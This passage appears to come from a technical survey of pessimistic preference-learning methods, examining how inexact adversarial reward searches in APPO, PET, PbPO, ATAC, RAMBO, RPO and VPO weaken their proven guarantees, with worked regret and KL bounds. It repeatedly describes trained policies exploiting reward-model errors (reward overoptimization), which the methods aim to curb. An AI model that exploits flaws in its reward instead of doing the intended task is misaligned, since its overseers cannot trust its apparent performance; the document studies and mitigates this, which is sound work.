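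The proof by Ji and colleagues has the same structure as APPO's. They combine three of the four terms in their decomposition to recover the critic's loss at f_t, then replace it with the loss at r* "due to pessimism". This replacement is valid because f_t is defined as the exact minimizer. Their optimization error term, which shrinks as 1/√T, covers only the policy updates. If the critic stops with its loss g_t above the minimum, the bound gains the average of g_t, again with a coefficient of one.

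The theorem sets λ in proportion to √n for n comparisons, so if the search leaves an excess of δ in the average prediction loss, the error bound grows by an amount proportional to √n·δ. To preserve the 1/√n rate, δ must be at most of order 1/n. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.00005 for the 20,000 comparisons that SPAC uses per round, whereas a reward model that rates all responses equally has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Developers rarely train language models to that precision, and because the loss is non-convex, they couldn't tell whether they had reached it.

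The implementation changes the problem as well as the precision. Ji and colleagues found that a weight as large as the theorem requires could make training numerically unstable. They set λ to 1.0 and put the critic's reward difference u, the policy's response against the average of the two recorded ones, through a smoothing function:

log(1 + e^u) in place of u.

Lowering u by a small amount always reduces the theoretical loss by the same amount. It reduces the smoothed loss by half as much at u = 0 and by about 5% as much at u = −3. The smoothed loss therefore barely pushes a response's score lower once it is somewhat below the scores of the recorded responses, even if the data would allow a much lower score. Because log(1 + e^u) is always greater than u, the smoothed minimum also lacks the certificate property that weak duality gives the full penalized minimum. The lower λ, in contrast,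 makes the critic harsher by letting it depart further from the comparisons. We don't know which effect is larger, so we can't say whether the implemented critic is harsher or more lenient than the one in the theorem.

One advantage of smoothing is that neither part of the new loss can fall below zero, so the loss can't be further above its minimum than its current value. Ji and colleagues report a loss near zero in the third and last round, which they interpret as a sign that SPAC was close to convergence. If this is the full training loss, the search had almost solved its problem on the training data. That is better evidence about an inner step than most papers offer, although the theorem concerns a different problem. The unsmoothed loss has no such floor, so a low value would not show how much lower it could go.

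The effect of a failed search also depends on where it starts. Each round begins with the new policy equal to the old one, which implies a reward of zero for every response, so a search that made no progress would leave the policy unchanged. If an adversary instead starts from the fitted reward and makes no progress, it returns the fitted reward, and the policy exploits that reward's errors.

### PET: an exact policy step and an inexact reward

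Xu and colleagues use a policy that selects among n samples from a fixed model, a procedure called best-of-n or rejection sampling. For any reward r, selecting by r itself earns at least as much under r as any other policy of this type. The best response to any reward is therefore available without training, and only the reward needs a search. They place PET among methods that train a policy and a reward against each other, a group that also includes Gupta and colleagues' *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025).

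Their theorem covers "the reward model solution to the minimax problem", meaning the reward whose best policy has the lowest penalized value. The proof relies on π̂ being the best policy for r̂ and on r̂ being the worst reward for π̂. The first condition holds by definition, but the second is guaranteed only if the pair is a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing alone.

A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose two rewards fit the data equally well. Under r₁, policy A is worth 1.0 and policy B is worth 0.9. Under r₂, A is worth 0 and B is worth 2.0. The best policy earns 1.0 under r₁ and 2.0 under r₂, so the exact solution is r₁, paired with A. But the worst reward for A is r₂. If r₂ is the true reward, choosing A loses 2.0 relative to B, which exceeds the proof's bound of J(B, r₂) − J(B, r₁) = 1.1. Besides an exact search, the theorem therefore needs a reward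 class and a set of policies for which a saddle point exists, and a class of neural networks doesn't guarantee that.

PET runs one epoch of gradient steps from the fitted reward, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the rate that Xu and colleagues later use to train a policy. They argue that the result is close to the most pessimistic reward that still fits the data. They correctly observe that an exact minimizer against a given policy gives that policy no higher a value than any reward with the same or lower prediction loss does. Because the fine-tuned reward predicts the comparisons as well as the original did, they conclude that it must be the most pessimistic of the well-fitting rewards.

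The conclusion doesn't follow, because a search that never moved from the original reward would also have a low prediction loss. Supporting the conclusion would require evidence that no other well-fitting reward gives the policy a lower value, which the prediction loss doesn't measure.

In the experiments, one epoch of adversarial fine-tuning was evidently enough to remove errors in the reward that PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, would otherwise have exploited. Xu and colleagues trained policies with PPO and no penalty for leaving the reference policy. The policy trained on the original reward won 7.2% of comparisons against human-written summaries, while the one trained on the fine-tuned reward won 40.8%.

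However, the theorem covers only best-of-n policies, so it does not apply to these PPO policies. A best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, from the model it samples from. The successful PPO policy had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy. The two baselines differ slightly, since best-of-n samples the same model at a higher temperature. The adversary searched for rewards that are bad for mild selection, and PPO then optimized the resulting reward much harder. This worked on a summarization task, which is encouraging, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

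### PbPO: an assumption the experiments could have met

Jia applies the max-min rule repeatedly, over K episodes. In each episode, PbPO gathers preference labels on responses that the existing comparisons cover poorly. It then computes the max-min policy over the likelihood-based confidence set, with the previous episode's policy as the reference. For linear rewards with d features, the theorem bounds the total shortfall over all episodes at order κ·d·√K, ignoring logarithms.

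The theorem applies to an algorithm that solves a "constrained min-max optimization problem" exactly in every episode. If an inexact inner step adds a constant shortfall g in each episode, the total over K episodes grows by g·K, which eventually exceeds any multiple of √K. The average shortfall per episode then levels off at g instead of falling towards zero.

Jia calls the exact problem "generally intractable" with neural networks and replaces it with a penalized version, in which the reward model takes a fixed number of gradient steps for each policy step. In the experiments, however, the reward model is a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. The penalized loss is then a linear function of the trainable weights plus β times a sum of logistic losses. This is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. Apart from the noise in sampled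 responses, the only obstacle is taking too few steps, especially in directions that the comparisons rarely cover.

Of the four methods, PbPO comes closest to meeting the assumptions of its own theorem. It differs from them in stopping after a set number of steps and in using one fixed β in place of the constraint. A developer could remove the first difference with more computation, and the second by adjusting β until the reward found has a misfit of exactly ζ.

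Jia's ablations show that the adversary has an effect. Training the reward on the comparisons alone, with no adversarial term, significantly lowered benchmark accuracy. Setting β to zero, so that the adversary ignores the comparisons, also hurt performance. But performance was about the same at β = 0.04 and 0.1, even though a higher β holds the adversary closer to the fitted reward. Benchmark accuracy is evidently too coarse to show how close the adversary came to the worst case.

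### Analyses that allow for inexact optimization

Li, Zhang and Jiang include the critic's tolerance explicitly in their bound for offline reinforcement learning, but they do not prove that any particular procedure meets it.

Nika and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, do analyse the optimization itself. They compare standard RLHF with DPO for linear rewards and log-linear policies, first assuming an oracle that solves each training problem exactly. They then replace the oracle with approximate optimization and prove that the additional error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. These training problems are fitting a reward or a policy to comparisons and training a policy on a fitted reward. None of them involves searching for the worst plausible reward, so their rates don't supply what is missing from the proofs above.

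Similar rates can be achieved for a linear reward, though. If the penalized loss curves upwards in every direction, and c is the ratio of its largest to its smallest curvature, gradient descent with a suitable step size multiplies the gap by at most 1 − 1/c per step. Reducing the gap a thousandfold then takes at most about 6.9·c steps, which is 690 for c = 100 and 69,000 for c = 10,000. A similar analysis of PbPO could replace the assumption of an exact minimum with a number of steps, which would grow as coverage became more uneven.

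To prove results about neural rewards, theorists have so far had to simplify the training process. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies pessimism for best-of-n selection, using a method modelled on random network distillation. One network learns to predict the output of another, and large prediction errors flag unfamiliar inputs. The paper's proofs cover linear models and two-layer networks "under an idealized optimization model". It presents this setting as a simplified abstraction meant to build intuition, not to describe real language or reward models. The paper states its idealization openly, whereas the one behind the APPO theorem appears only in the proof of a lemma in the appendix.

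## Does training the policy and the adversary in turns remove the problem?

Practical methods such as APPO update the adversary with one gradient step, then the policy with another, and repeat this many thousands of times. If the adversary stops short of the worst-case reward in one round, it can continue from there in the next, so its errors might shrink or cancel over the run. This has been proven for linear rewards, but only for a random mixture of all the policies in the run, and developers usually deploy just one of them.

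### Regret in a repeated game

Treat training as a game of T rounds. In round t the policy player chooses π_t, the adversary chooses a reward r_t from the confidence set R, and the policy earns J(π_t, r_t), its expected reward minus the reference policy's under r_t. A player's regret is how much worse it did, on average, than it would have done with one fixed choice against the same moves by its opponent. We measure the policy's regret against the comparator π_c, and the adversary's against the best fixed reward in R:

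policy regret = (1/T)·Σ [ J(π_c, r_t) − J(π_t, r_t) ]

adversary regret = (1/T)·Σ J(π_t, r_t) − min over r in R of (1/T)·Σ J(π_t, r).

Let π̄ be the mixture that draws one of the T policies at random and uses it for a whole response. Its value under any reward is the average of the T policies' values. The shortfall of each round's policy splits into three differences:

J*(π_c) − J*(π_t) = [ J*(π_c) − J(π_c, r_t) ] + [ J(π_c, r_t) − J(π_t, r_t) ] + [ J(π_t, r_t) − J*(π_t) ].

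The opening bracket is at most the statistical term, because r_t lies in R and so gives π_c at least the value V(π_c). The middle one averages to the policy regret. The last is at most the round's inner gap ε(π_t), because V(π_t) ≤ J*(π_t). Averaging over the rounds gives

J*(π_c) − J*(π̄) ≤ statistical term + policy regret + (1/T)·Σ ε(π_t).

This is the bound for a single returned policy, except that the policy regret replaces the outer gap ω and the average inner gap replaces the gap at the returned policy.

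### An adversary that never finds the worst reward

We can do better by averaging the last bracket before bounding it. The true reward r* is one of the fixed rewards in R, so the average of J(π_t, r_t) − J*(π_t) is at most the adversary regret. Therefore

J*(π_c) − J*(π̄) ≤ statistical term + policy regret + adversary regret.

When the policy and the adversary train in turns, no round requires the worst-case reward. The adversary regret compares the rewards r_t with the single fixed reward that is worst on average across the run's policies, while each round's gap compares r_t with the worst reward for that round's policy. The regret is therefore never larger than the average gap. If the developer reports the average computed value over the run as the mixture's value, the regret also equals the mixture's inner gap.

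The difference can be large. Suppose the comparisons never set a long answer against a short one, so that a plausible reward gives q to every long answer and −q to every short one, with q anywhere from −1 to 1. Let p be the policy's share of long answers minus its share of short ones, and let the reference write both equally often. The policy's value is then p·q and its pessimistic value is −|p|. Suppose the players go through these four rounds again and again:

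| Round | p | q | Computed value | Pessimistic value | Inner gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The average gap is 1, but neither player has any regret. The values of q sum to zero, so no fixed policy would have earned more, and the values of p sum to zero, so no fixed reward would have lowered the average. The mixture of the run's policies writes long and short answers equally often and has a pessimistic value of 0, the best possible, although each policy on its own has a pessimistic value of −1.

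### What it takes to have low regret

With linear rewards, the adversary needs only one gradient step per round. It moves the weights θ a small distance against x_t, the current policy's average features minus the reference's. If that takes θ outside the confidence set, the adversary moves it to the nearest point inside. The adversary's average regret is then at most G·D/√T after T rounds, where G is the largest length of x_t and D is the diameter of the set. With G = 1 and D = 5, this bound falls to 0.05 after 10,000 rounds. Poor coverage stretches the set, and if D rises to 20, reaching the same bound takes 160,000 rounds.

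This method is unnecessary when the reward set is an ellipsoid, because the worst-case reward has a formula. It is more useful for FREEHAND's likelihood-based set with linear rewards, which is convex but has no such formula for the worst-case reward.

The regret bound for gradient steps comes from online learning, and Ben-Tal and colleagues use it to solve robust optimization problems. In their simpler algorithm, the adversary takes one projected gradient step per round, and a solver then finds a decision that meets the constraints to within a tolerance ε for the adversary's current parameters. After G²D²/ε² rounds, the average of the decisions violates no constraint by more than 2ε, whatever parameters the adversary picks. One ε comes from the solver's tolerance and the other from the adversary's average regret.

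In their other algorithm, which has the fourfold tolerance, the adversary adds up the effects of all decisions so far, adds a random perturbation, and searches for the worst parameters against the total. The search errors don't build up over the rounds.

This algorithm can handle neural rewards only if the objective is linear in the adversary's choice. We can make it linear by representing a reward function as a list of its values on every possible response, instead of by its weights, but the bound on the number of rounds can then grow in proportion to the number of responses.

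Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan also replace the solver with gradient steps. Each player reacts only to the other's earlier moves. Both regrets shrink as 1/√T after T rounds, so reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. In a preliminary test on portfolio problems, full solvers were faster on small problems and gradient steps were faster on large ones. Their proofs also cover an adversary that comes within a tolerance of the worst case in every round, and they give a stopping rule for that case that can end with a single round's solution.

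All these results assume that the adversary's problem is convex or that a reliable search exists. A neural adversary trained by gradient steps can have high regret indefinitely. In the earlier example of a reward model with an inactive length penalty, the adversary failed to find a possible drop of 20 in the reward of 500-word answers because the penalty's gradient was zero. If every policy in the run writes such answers, the adversary's average regret is at least 20, however many rounds are run.

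### Why a nearly worst reward still helps the policy

Suppose the adversary does search for the worst reward in each round and stops ε above it. How we describe policies then determines whether the reward it finds is a good guide for the policy.

Describe a policy by the probability p_π(τ) that it gives to each trajectory τ. Its value under r is the sum of (p_π(τ) − p_ref(τ))·r(τ), which is linear in these probabilities. The pessimistic value V is a minimum of linear functions and is therefore concave. Let r̃ be the reward found for π. For any other policy π′,

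V(π′) ≤ J(π′, r̃) = J(π, r̃) + Σ (p_π′(τ) − p_π(τ))·r̃(τ) ≤ V(π) + ε + Σ (p_π′(τ) − p_π(τ))·r̃(τ).

A reward with this property is an ε-supergradient of V at π. If π′ beats π by more than ε in pessimistic value, the last sum must be positive, so π′ also beats π under the inexact reward r̃. A policy that improves on π in pessimistic value can therefore fail to beat it under r̃ only if the improvement is at most ε.

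Averaging the inequality over the run shows that V(π_c) exceeds the average of V(π_t) by at most the policy regret plus the average gap. At least one policy in the run is as good as the average, so small gaps imply that the run contains a good single policy. The four-round example shows that low adversary regret doesn't imply this.

The argument fails for the weights of a neural network. Trajectory probabilities depend nonlinearly on the weights, so V need not be concave in them, and the slope at the current weights doesn't limit the gain from moving to other weights. Take a policy with one weight w that gives a good answer with probability σ(w) and otherwise a bad answer worth 1 less. At w = −10 the slope is about 0.00005. If the inequality held for weights, moving to w = 10 could gain at most 0.0009 plus ε. The true gain is almost 1, even if the adversary is exact and ε is zero. Gradient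 ascent would still reach w = 10 in this example, but very slowly. With many weights it can also stop at a local optimum, so the policy regret has no general bound either.

### What a developer loses by deploying one policy

A mixture is awkward to deploy because the developer has to store every policy and draw one for each response. Averaging the networks' weights doesn't produce the same behaviour. If the developer ships a single checkpoint instead, the average gap is no longer the relevant number.

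Suppose the inner gap is 0.05 in 95 of 100 rounds and 1.5 in the other five. The mixture adds the average gap, about 0.12, to the bound. A single policy adds its own gap, which may be 1.5. A checkpoint drawn at random has a 5% chance of having that larger gap. The last checkpoint may be riskier, since the policy has often moved furthest from the data by then.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest computed value is worse still. If all 100 policies have a pessimistic value of 0.5, the computed value is 2.0 in the five lenient rounds and 0.55 in the others, so this rule always picks a policy with a gap of 1.5.

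The policy regret is also an average. An average regret of 0.01 over 10,000 rounds adds up to 100, so the final round can be as bad as the range of rewards allows.

Training longer may not help. In the example with long and short answers, if both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, p becomes p + ηq and q becomes q − ηp, so p² + q² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the distance from the balanced solution doubles about every 139 steps until p or q reaches its limit. The average of each player's moves approaches the solution, but the latest moves circle it without getting closer.

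The mixture isn't always safer than the last policy, though. If the gap is 1.5 in the first tenth of the run and 0.05 afterwards, it averages 0.195 for the mixture but is only 0.05 for the last policy. A developer can leave the early rounds out of the mixture and loosen the regret bounds only modestly. If both players take projected gradient steps of a fixed size suited to the whole run, the bounds on their average regrets over the second half are 1.5 times those for the whole run.

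Another option is to train one network to imitate the mixture. If the probabilities that the network and the mixture assign to any set of responses differ by at most δ, and rewards span a range B, the value changes by at most δ·B. For δ = 0.02 and B = 5, the change is at most 0.1.

Some algorithms also have a guarantee for their final solution. *A Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Oracle-Based Robust Optimization* (Besancon and Kurtz, 2024) adds a quadratic penalty that limits how far the adversary moves from a fixed scenario. The penalty changes the worst-case value by at most ε/2 and makes the worst case vary smoothly with the decision. In round t, the algorithm finds the best decision against the current worst case and blends it into the running solution with weight 2/(t + 1). The running solution comes within ε of the optimum after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². But it is a weighted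 average of the decisions found along the way, so if the decisions are policies, it is still a mixture.

### What ATAC and RAMBO prove, and what they run

Two methods from offline reinforcement learning, ATAC and RAMBO, show how far practice departs from these guarantees. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces ATAC. In RAMBO, by Rigter and colleagues, the adversary alters a learned model of the environment.

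| Work | Adversary in the proof | Solution the proof covers | What the experiments use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tal and colleagues | One gradient step, or a search within a tolerance | Average of all decisions | Worked examples only |
| Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan | Usually one gradient step | Weighted average | Gradient steps on portfolio problems |
| Besancon and Kurtz | Exact solution of a smoothed problem | Running average | The same algorithm |
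| Cheng and colleagues | Exact minimum | Mixture of all policies | One gradient step; last policy or best of nine |
| Rigter and colleagues | Exact minimum | Max-min policy | 1,000 gradient steps; last ten iterations |

ATAC learns from data that record rewards directly. Its adversary is a critic f that estimates the total future reward of each action. The critic minimizes

average of [ f(s, policy's action) − f(s, recorded action) ] + β·(squared inconsistency with the recorded rewards and transitions).

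The adversary searches for an explanation of the data under which the policy does worse than the behaviour that generated the data. The theorem assumes that the adversary finds an exact minimum in every round and that the policy update has low regret, and it applies to the mixture of the policies from all rounds. The statistical error shrinks as N^(−1/3), where N is the number of recorded transitions. Cheng and colleagues could get N^(−1/2) by replacing the penalty with a constraint, but they consider that version hard to implement.

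They also prove that the mixture performs at least about as well as the recorded behaviour for a wide range of β, "regardless of the quality of the learned critic". The critic can be a poor estimate of the policy's value, but it must still minimize its loss. As with APPO, an unfinished search weakens the guarantee. If the critic's loss is above its minimum by g on average, the bound grows by g/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on future rewards. In the experiments γ is 0.99, so an average excess of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound, on a scale where the total reward can reach 100 times the largest single reward.

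The implementation updates the critic and the policy with one gradient step each, and the critic's step size is a thousand times the policy's. This is meant to keep the critic close to its minimum, since the policy hardly moves while the critic catches up. The approach is sensible, but nobody measured how close the critic stayed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizer has no formal regret guarantee for neural networks. They know of a provably efficient policy update only for linear function approximation with softmax policies.

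Because the last policy has no convergence guarantee, Cheng and colleagues report both its score and the score of the best of nine checkpoints. On some tasks the two were almost equal, as on one hopping dataset, where they were 102.5 and 102.8. On another hopping dataset the last policy scored 85.6 and the best checkpoint 102.8, and on a pen-handling task the scores were 53.1 and 79.3. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the best of nine noisy scores will be higher than a typical one, and from tuning β separately for the two kinds of score. They also chose checkpoints by performance in the real environment, which a developer with only preference data cannot do.

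The policies within the runs varied even more. On the dataset where the two scores nearly matched, about 30% of policies from the 100th epoch onwards earned at most 10% of the recorded behaviour's return, while half earned more than six times that return. These figures pool nine values of β and ten random seeds, so bad settings probably account for much of the spread.

RAMBO's guarantee comes from earlier work by Uehara and Sun and holds for the exact max-min solution. The algorithm alternates 1,000 gradient steps for the policy with 1,000 for the adversary, repeating this 2,000 times. The adversary continues from its previous model each turn, so the model can become more pessimistic from one turn to the next. The direction of the adversary's steps depends on the same critic that trains the policy, so an error in that critic affects both.

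Rigter and colleagues describe the resulting value function as "initially optimistic" and see this as an advantage. On a toy problem, their policy got stuck in poor local optima less often than that of COMBO, a method that penalizes values outside the data throughout training. Their method's average score over 20 seeds was 1.49, compared with 1.41 for COMBO. Early optimism does no harm if the adversary has caught up by the time the developer picks a policy. But it may not catch up. They also found that when the adversarial term had too little weight, the model changed too slowly for the adversary to have any effect.

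Their published scores average the last ten iterations of training. A mixture's expected return is the average of its members' returns, so these scores estimate the performance of a mixture of the policies from those ten iterations rather than of any one policy.

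## Does it help to solve for the reward first and the policy second?

Training the reward and the policy in turns produces either a mixture of policies or a single policy that the theorem doesn't cover. A KL penalty on the policy can avoid this, because the best policy for any given reward then has a formula. The developer can search over rewards alone and use the formula to compute a single policy from the result. But the reward search still has to succeed, and a small error in it can change the policy a lot.

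### From a max-min problem to one loss

Let π₀ be the model that training starts from. Subtract from each policy's value ρ times its KL divergence from π₀, averaged over prompts, and use a penalized likelihood in place of the confidence set. The objective is then

F(π, r) = E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − ρ·KL(π‖π₀) + β·g(r),

where g(r) is the misfit of the reward. The max-min rule picks the policy whose lowest F over all rewards is highest. Now reverse the order, so that the adversary commits to a reward and the policy responds. The best response is

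π_r(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/ρ) / Z_r(x),

where Z_r(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Its score is

M(r) = max over π of F(π, r) = ρ·E[log Z_r(x)] − E_ref[r] + β·g(r).

The first term is a soft maximum of the reward over all responses. Minimizing M therefore finds a reward that fits the comparisons but under which even the best policy gains little over the reference.

As in SPAC, a developer can avoid computing Z_r(x) by solving the formula for the reward. This gives r = ρ·log(π_r/π₀) + ρ·log Z_r, and substituting it into E_ref[r] leaves

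M(r) = −ρ·E_ref[ log( π_r(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) ] + β·g(r).

Z_r cancels both here and in the misfit, and g becomes the DPO loss minus a constant. The remaining loss is on the policy's own network. It is the DPO loss plus an ordinary supervised fine-tuning term, which raises the probability of the reference's responses.

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) call the resulting method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). It adds ηρ times the supervised loss to the average DPO loss, where η corresponds to 1/β. In their experiments, the reference is the distribution of preferred responses in the data.

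Suppose three responses a, b and c have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and a is preferred to b in the only comparison. DPO drives the probability of b to zero but doesn't determine how to divide the rest between a and c, so it may give c half of the probability. RPO's added term also maximizes the probability of a, which leaves nothing for c.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) reaches nearly the same loss from the other direction. It fits a reward by maximum likelihood, with an extra term equal to α times the value that the best policy would earn under that reward. In the offline setting, this term penalizes rewards that make that value high, while the online version reverses the sign to encourage exploration. To remove the arbitrary offset in the reward, VPO requires the average reward of a fixed "calibration policy" to be zero. *Statistical Foundations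 of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates VPO with a calibrated value that doesn't change when the same amount is added to the reward of every response to a prompt.

The offline VPO loss is the DPO loss, summed over the comparisons, plus αρ times the supervised loss on the calibration policy's responses. If there are N comparisons, α = Nη, and both methods use the same reference, this loss has the same minimizer as the RPO loss. If the calibration policy is π₀, the added term equals αρ·KL(π₀‖π), where the KL divergence is in the opposite direction from the one in F.

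### When the order makes no difference

The lowest M(r) is never below the max-min value, because whichever of the reward and policy is chosen second can be chosen to suit the first. The two values are equal under the conditions of Fan's 1953 minimax theorem. On the policy side, RPO allows every policy that gives positive probability only to responses π₀ can produce. This set is convex, and F is concave in the policy's probabilities. On the reward side, the class must be compact and "convex-like", which means that for any two rewards in the class and any weights, the class must contain a reward whose F is no higher than the weighted average of theirs under every policy. A convex class is convex-like because F is linear in the reward apart from a convex misfit. Linear rewards with a closed, bounded and convex set of weights therefore meet both requirements.

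Under these conditions, the max-min policy π° and the reward r° that minimizes M form a saddle point, which the proof for PET also requires. Because of the KL penalty, r° has only one best policy, so π_r° must be π°. An exact search over rewards therefore returns the max-min policy.

### A square root in place of a sum

Suppose the search stops at a reward r̃ with M(r̃) at most ε above the minimum. How far is its policy π_r̃ from π°?

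- The minimum of M equals the lowest value of F(π°, r) over all rewards, by the saddle point, so it is at most F(π°, r̃).
- Therefore M(r̃) − F(π°, r̃) ≤ ε.
- For any policy π, M(r̃) − F(π, r̃) = ρ·KL(π‖π_r̃), an identity that Liu, Lu and colleagues use to show that the best policy is unique.

Together these give

ρ·KL(π°‖π_r̃) ≤ ε.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses:

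TV(π°, π_r̃) ≤ √( ε/(2ρ) ).

With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, the KL divergence is at most 0.2 and the total variation distance at most 0.32. If rewards span a range B, the policy's true value can change by up to 0.32·B. This bound scales with the square root of ε, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the bound only 10 times smaller. In the direct form, an inner gap of 0.01 at the returned policy adds only 0.01 to the bound.

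The earlier example, where long answers have reward q and short ones −q for an unknown q between −1 and 1, nearly reaches this upper bound. If π₀ writes both kinds equally often, M(q) = ρ·log cosh(q/ρ). This is lowest at q = 0, so the max-min policy also writes long answers 50% of the time. With ρ = 0.05, a search that stops at q = 0.033 leaves M only 0.01 above its minimum, but the resulting policy writes long answers 79% of the time. The total variation distance between the two policies is 0.29, and the bound is 0.32. If the true q is −1, the policy from the stopped search has value −0.57, while the max-min policy has value 0.

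The additive bound still holds here. The reward found is nearly optimal for M, but it is far from the worst reward for the policy it produces. That policy's value is 0.02 under the reward found and −0.57 under the worst plausible reward, so the inner gap is 0.59. A developer who measures the search error by M would see an error of 0.01. M is also not a certificate, because even at its exact minimum it equals the best penalized worst-case score, and when the search stops short of the minimum, M is above that score.

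Reward errors change the policy less when they lie in directions the comparisons cover well. The excess in M has two parts, ρ·KL(π°‖π_r̃) and the amount by which F(π°, r̃) exceeds its minimum, and only the first measures how far the policy moves. If the comparisons constrained q so tightly that nine tenths of the 0.01 excess came from the second part, the total variation distance would be at most 0.1.

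The same square root appears in convex optimization when a solver works on a dual problem and then recovers the original solution. Lu and Johansson (2015), in *Convergence analysis of approximate primal solutions in dual first-order methods*, prove that the recovered solution lies within √(2ε/θ) of the optimum, where ε is the dual error and θ measures how strongly the objective curves. Their bound on the error in the objective is also of order √ε. An accelerated gradient method can compensate for the square root, because its dual error falls as 1/k² after k steps and the error in the recovered solution therefore falls as 1/k. These rates require a convex problem.

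Raising ρ makes the policy less sensitive, but it also holds the policy closer to π₀, which can add a loss of up to ρ·KL(π_c‖π₀) relative to the comparator. If this divergence is 5, rewards span a range of 1 and ε = 0.01, the sum of the two losses is smallest at ρ ≈ 0.037, where it is about 0.55. At the best ρ, the sum shrinks only as the cube root of ε, so making ε a thousand times smaller reduces the sum tenfold, to 0.055.

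### The published theorems set the error to zero

The RPO theorem applies to the policy of a reward that minimizes M exactly. In its proof, the difference between M at the reward found and the worst-case score of π° is a sum of two nonnegative parts. This sum is zero, so both parts must be zero. With an inexact search, the sum is ε instead, and the derivation above starts from there. Neither the theorem nor its corollary on sample size includes a term for ε.

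The theorem sets ρ = 1/√N, so the KL penalty weakens as data accumulate and the policy becomes more sensitive to the search error ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, including this error adds a term of at most √(ε·√N/2). With ε fixed at 0.01, that limit is 0.22 for 100 comparisons and 0.71 for 10,000. Beyond 40,000 comparisons it exceeds 1, the full range of the reward, and so is uninformative. To keep the extra term at 0.01 with 10,000 comparisons, the search would have to come within 0.000002 of the minimum.

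The training loss understates the error. RPO's loss is η·M plus a constant, so an excess of δ in the loss means ε = δ/η. The total variation bound is informative (below 1) only if δ is less than 2ηρ, twice the weight on the supervised term. In one series of experiments, Liu, Lu and colleagues set η = 0.005 and ρ = 0.01 and trained for one epoch. With the loss as written, training would have had to end within 0.0001 of the minimum for the bound to be informative. If 0.005 was the whole weight on the supervised term in the code, the threshold is 0.01. Either threshold is hard to meet for a loss that starts near 0.69.

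The VPO theorem covers only linear rewards, and its proof relies on an exact solution in two places. First, it uses the fact that the gradient is zero at the minimum, apart from the calibration constraint's contribution, to bound the distance between the VPO reward and the maximum-likelihood reward. Second, it uses the saddle point to show that the reward found doesn't overestimate the policy's value by more than a term for the reward's misfit.

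We can repair the second step for an inexact search. The slope of M at r̃ is the same as the slope of F(π_r̃, r) in r at r̃, a fact that Cen and colleagues use to establish the saddle point. If F is convex in the reward's weights, then for every plausible reward r,

F(π_r̃, r̃) − F(π_r̃, r) ≤ (length of the gradient of M at r̃) × (distance from r̃ to r).

This error adds directly to the bound, without a square root. In the example, the slope at q = 0.033 is 0.57 and the farthest plausible reward is 1.03 away. Their product, 0.59, equals the inner gap. For linear rewards, the size of the gradient is therefore a much better warning than the loss, which was off by only 0.01.

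### When the reward or the policy is a neural network

With neural networks, the swap can fail even if the search doesn't get stuck, because the class of functions that networks of a given size can represent is usually not convex. Representing the average of two networks' outputs may require a larger network.

Let Δ be the amount by which the lowest M(r) exceeds the max-min value. Repeating the derivation without a saddle point gives ρ·KL(π°‖π_r̃) ≤ ε + Δ. For example, suppose the reward class in the long-and-short example contains only q = 1 and q = −1. With ρ = 0.05, both have M = 0.97, so an exact search returns one of them. The resulting policy gives almost only long answers or almost only short ones, and its true value may be −1. The max-min policy gives half of each and has value 0. Since ε is zero and Δ is 0.97, the whole loss comes from swapping the max and the min.

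Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this can happen to RPO-style losses. Without convexity, which they regard as unrealistic for language models, DPO plus a supervised term can fall short of a well-covered comparator by a constant amount. This is a worst-case result. Δ may be small in practice, because a large network can often approximate the average of two others, but nobody has measured it.

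As Huang and colleagues point out, the optimistic online version does not need this condition. It maximizes over both the reward and the policy, and two maximizations can be done in either order, whereas the pessimistic version has to swap a minimum with a maximum.

Training a policy network in place of a reward also limits the search to rewards whose best policies the network can represent, and the true reward r* may not be among them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward in this limited set, as measured by a weighted KL divergence. The resulting policy can reverse the order of preferences even with unlimited clean data. RPO and VPO contain the DPO loss, so they face the same risk. A better search wouldn't fix this, because the assumption that the confidence set contains r* has failed.

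Huang and colleagues avoid the swap. Their method, χPO, changes one line of the DPO loss to penalize the policy with a mixture of the KL and χ² divergences. The χ² part grows quickly when a policy gives high probability to responses that the data rarely contain, so the penalty supplies the pessimism without an adversary. Their guarantee requires the data to cover only the comparator and doesn't require a convex class. A developer still has to minimize a non-convex loss over the network's weights.

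The experiments with RPO and VPO don't show how close the searches came to the minimum. In simulated problems with 10 or 50 possible responses, Cen and colleagues ran 1,000 gradient steps, and VPO consistently came closer to the best policy's performance than a method that maximized the fitted reward. The loss is convex in those problems, so enough steps would reach the minimum, but this isn't guaranteed for language models. GPT-4 chose RPO's answers over DPO's in 56% of 150 comparisons for one model and 54% for another, differences that could be due to chance. RPO also kept the probability of preferred responses higher during training, but a supervised term on those responses would tend to do that even if the implied reward was far from the minimum of M.

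## How can one check the inner step and restore the guarantee?

A developer can check how close an adversary came to the worst-case reward by computing upper and lower bounds on the pessimistic value of the returned policy π̂. If the inner gap at π̂ is too large, the developer can correct for it or switch to a method whose worst case has a formula.

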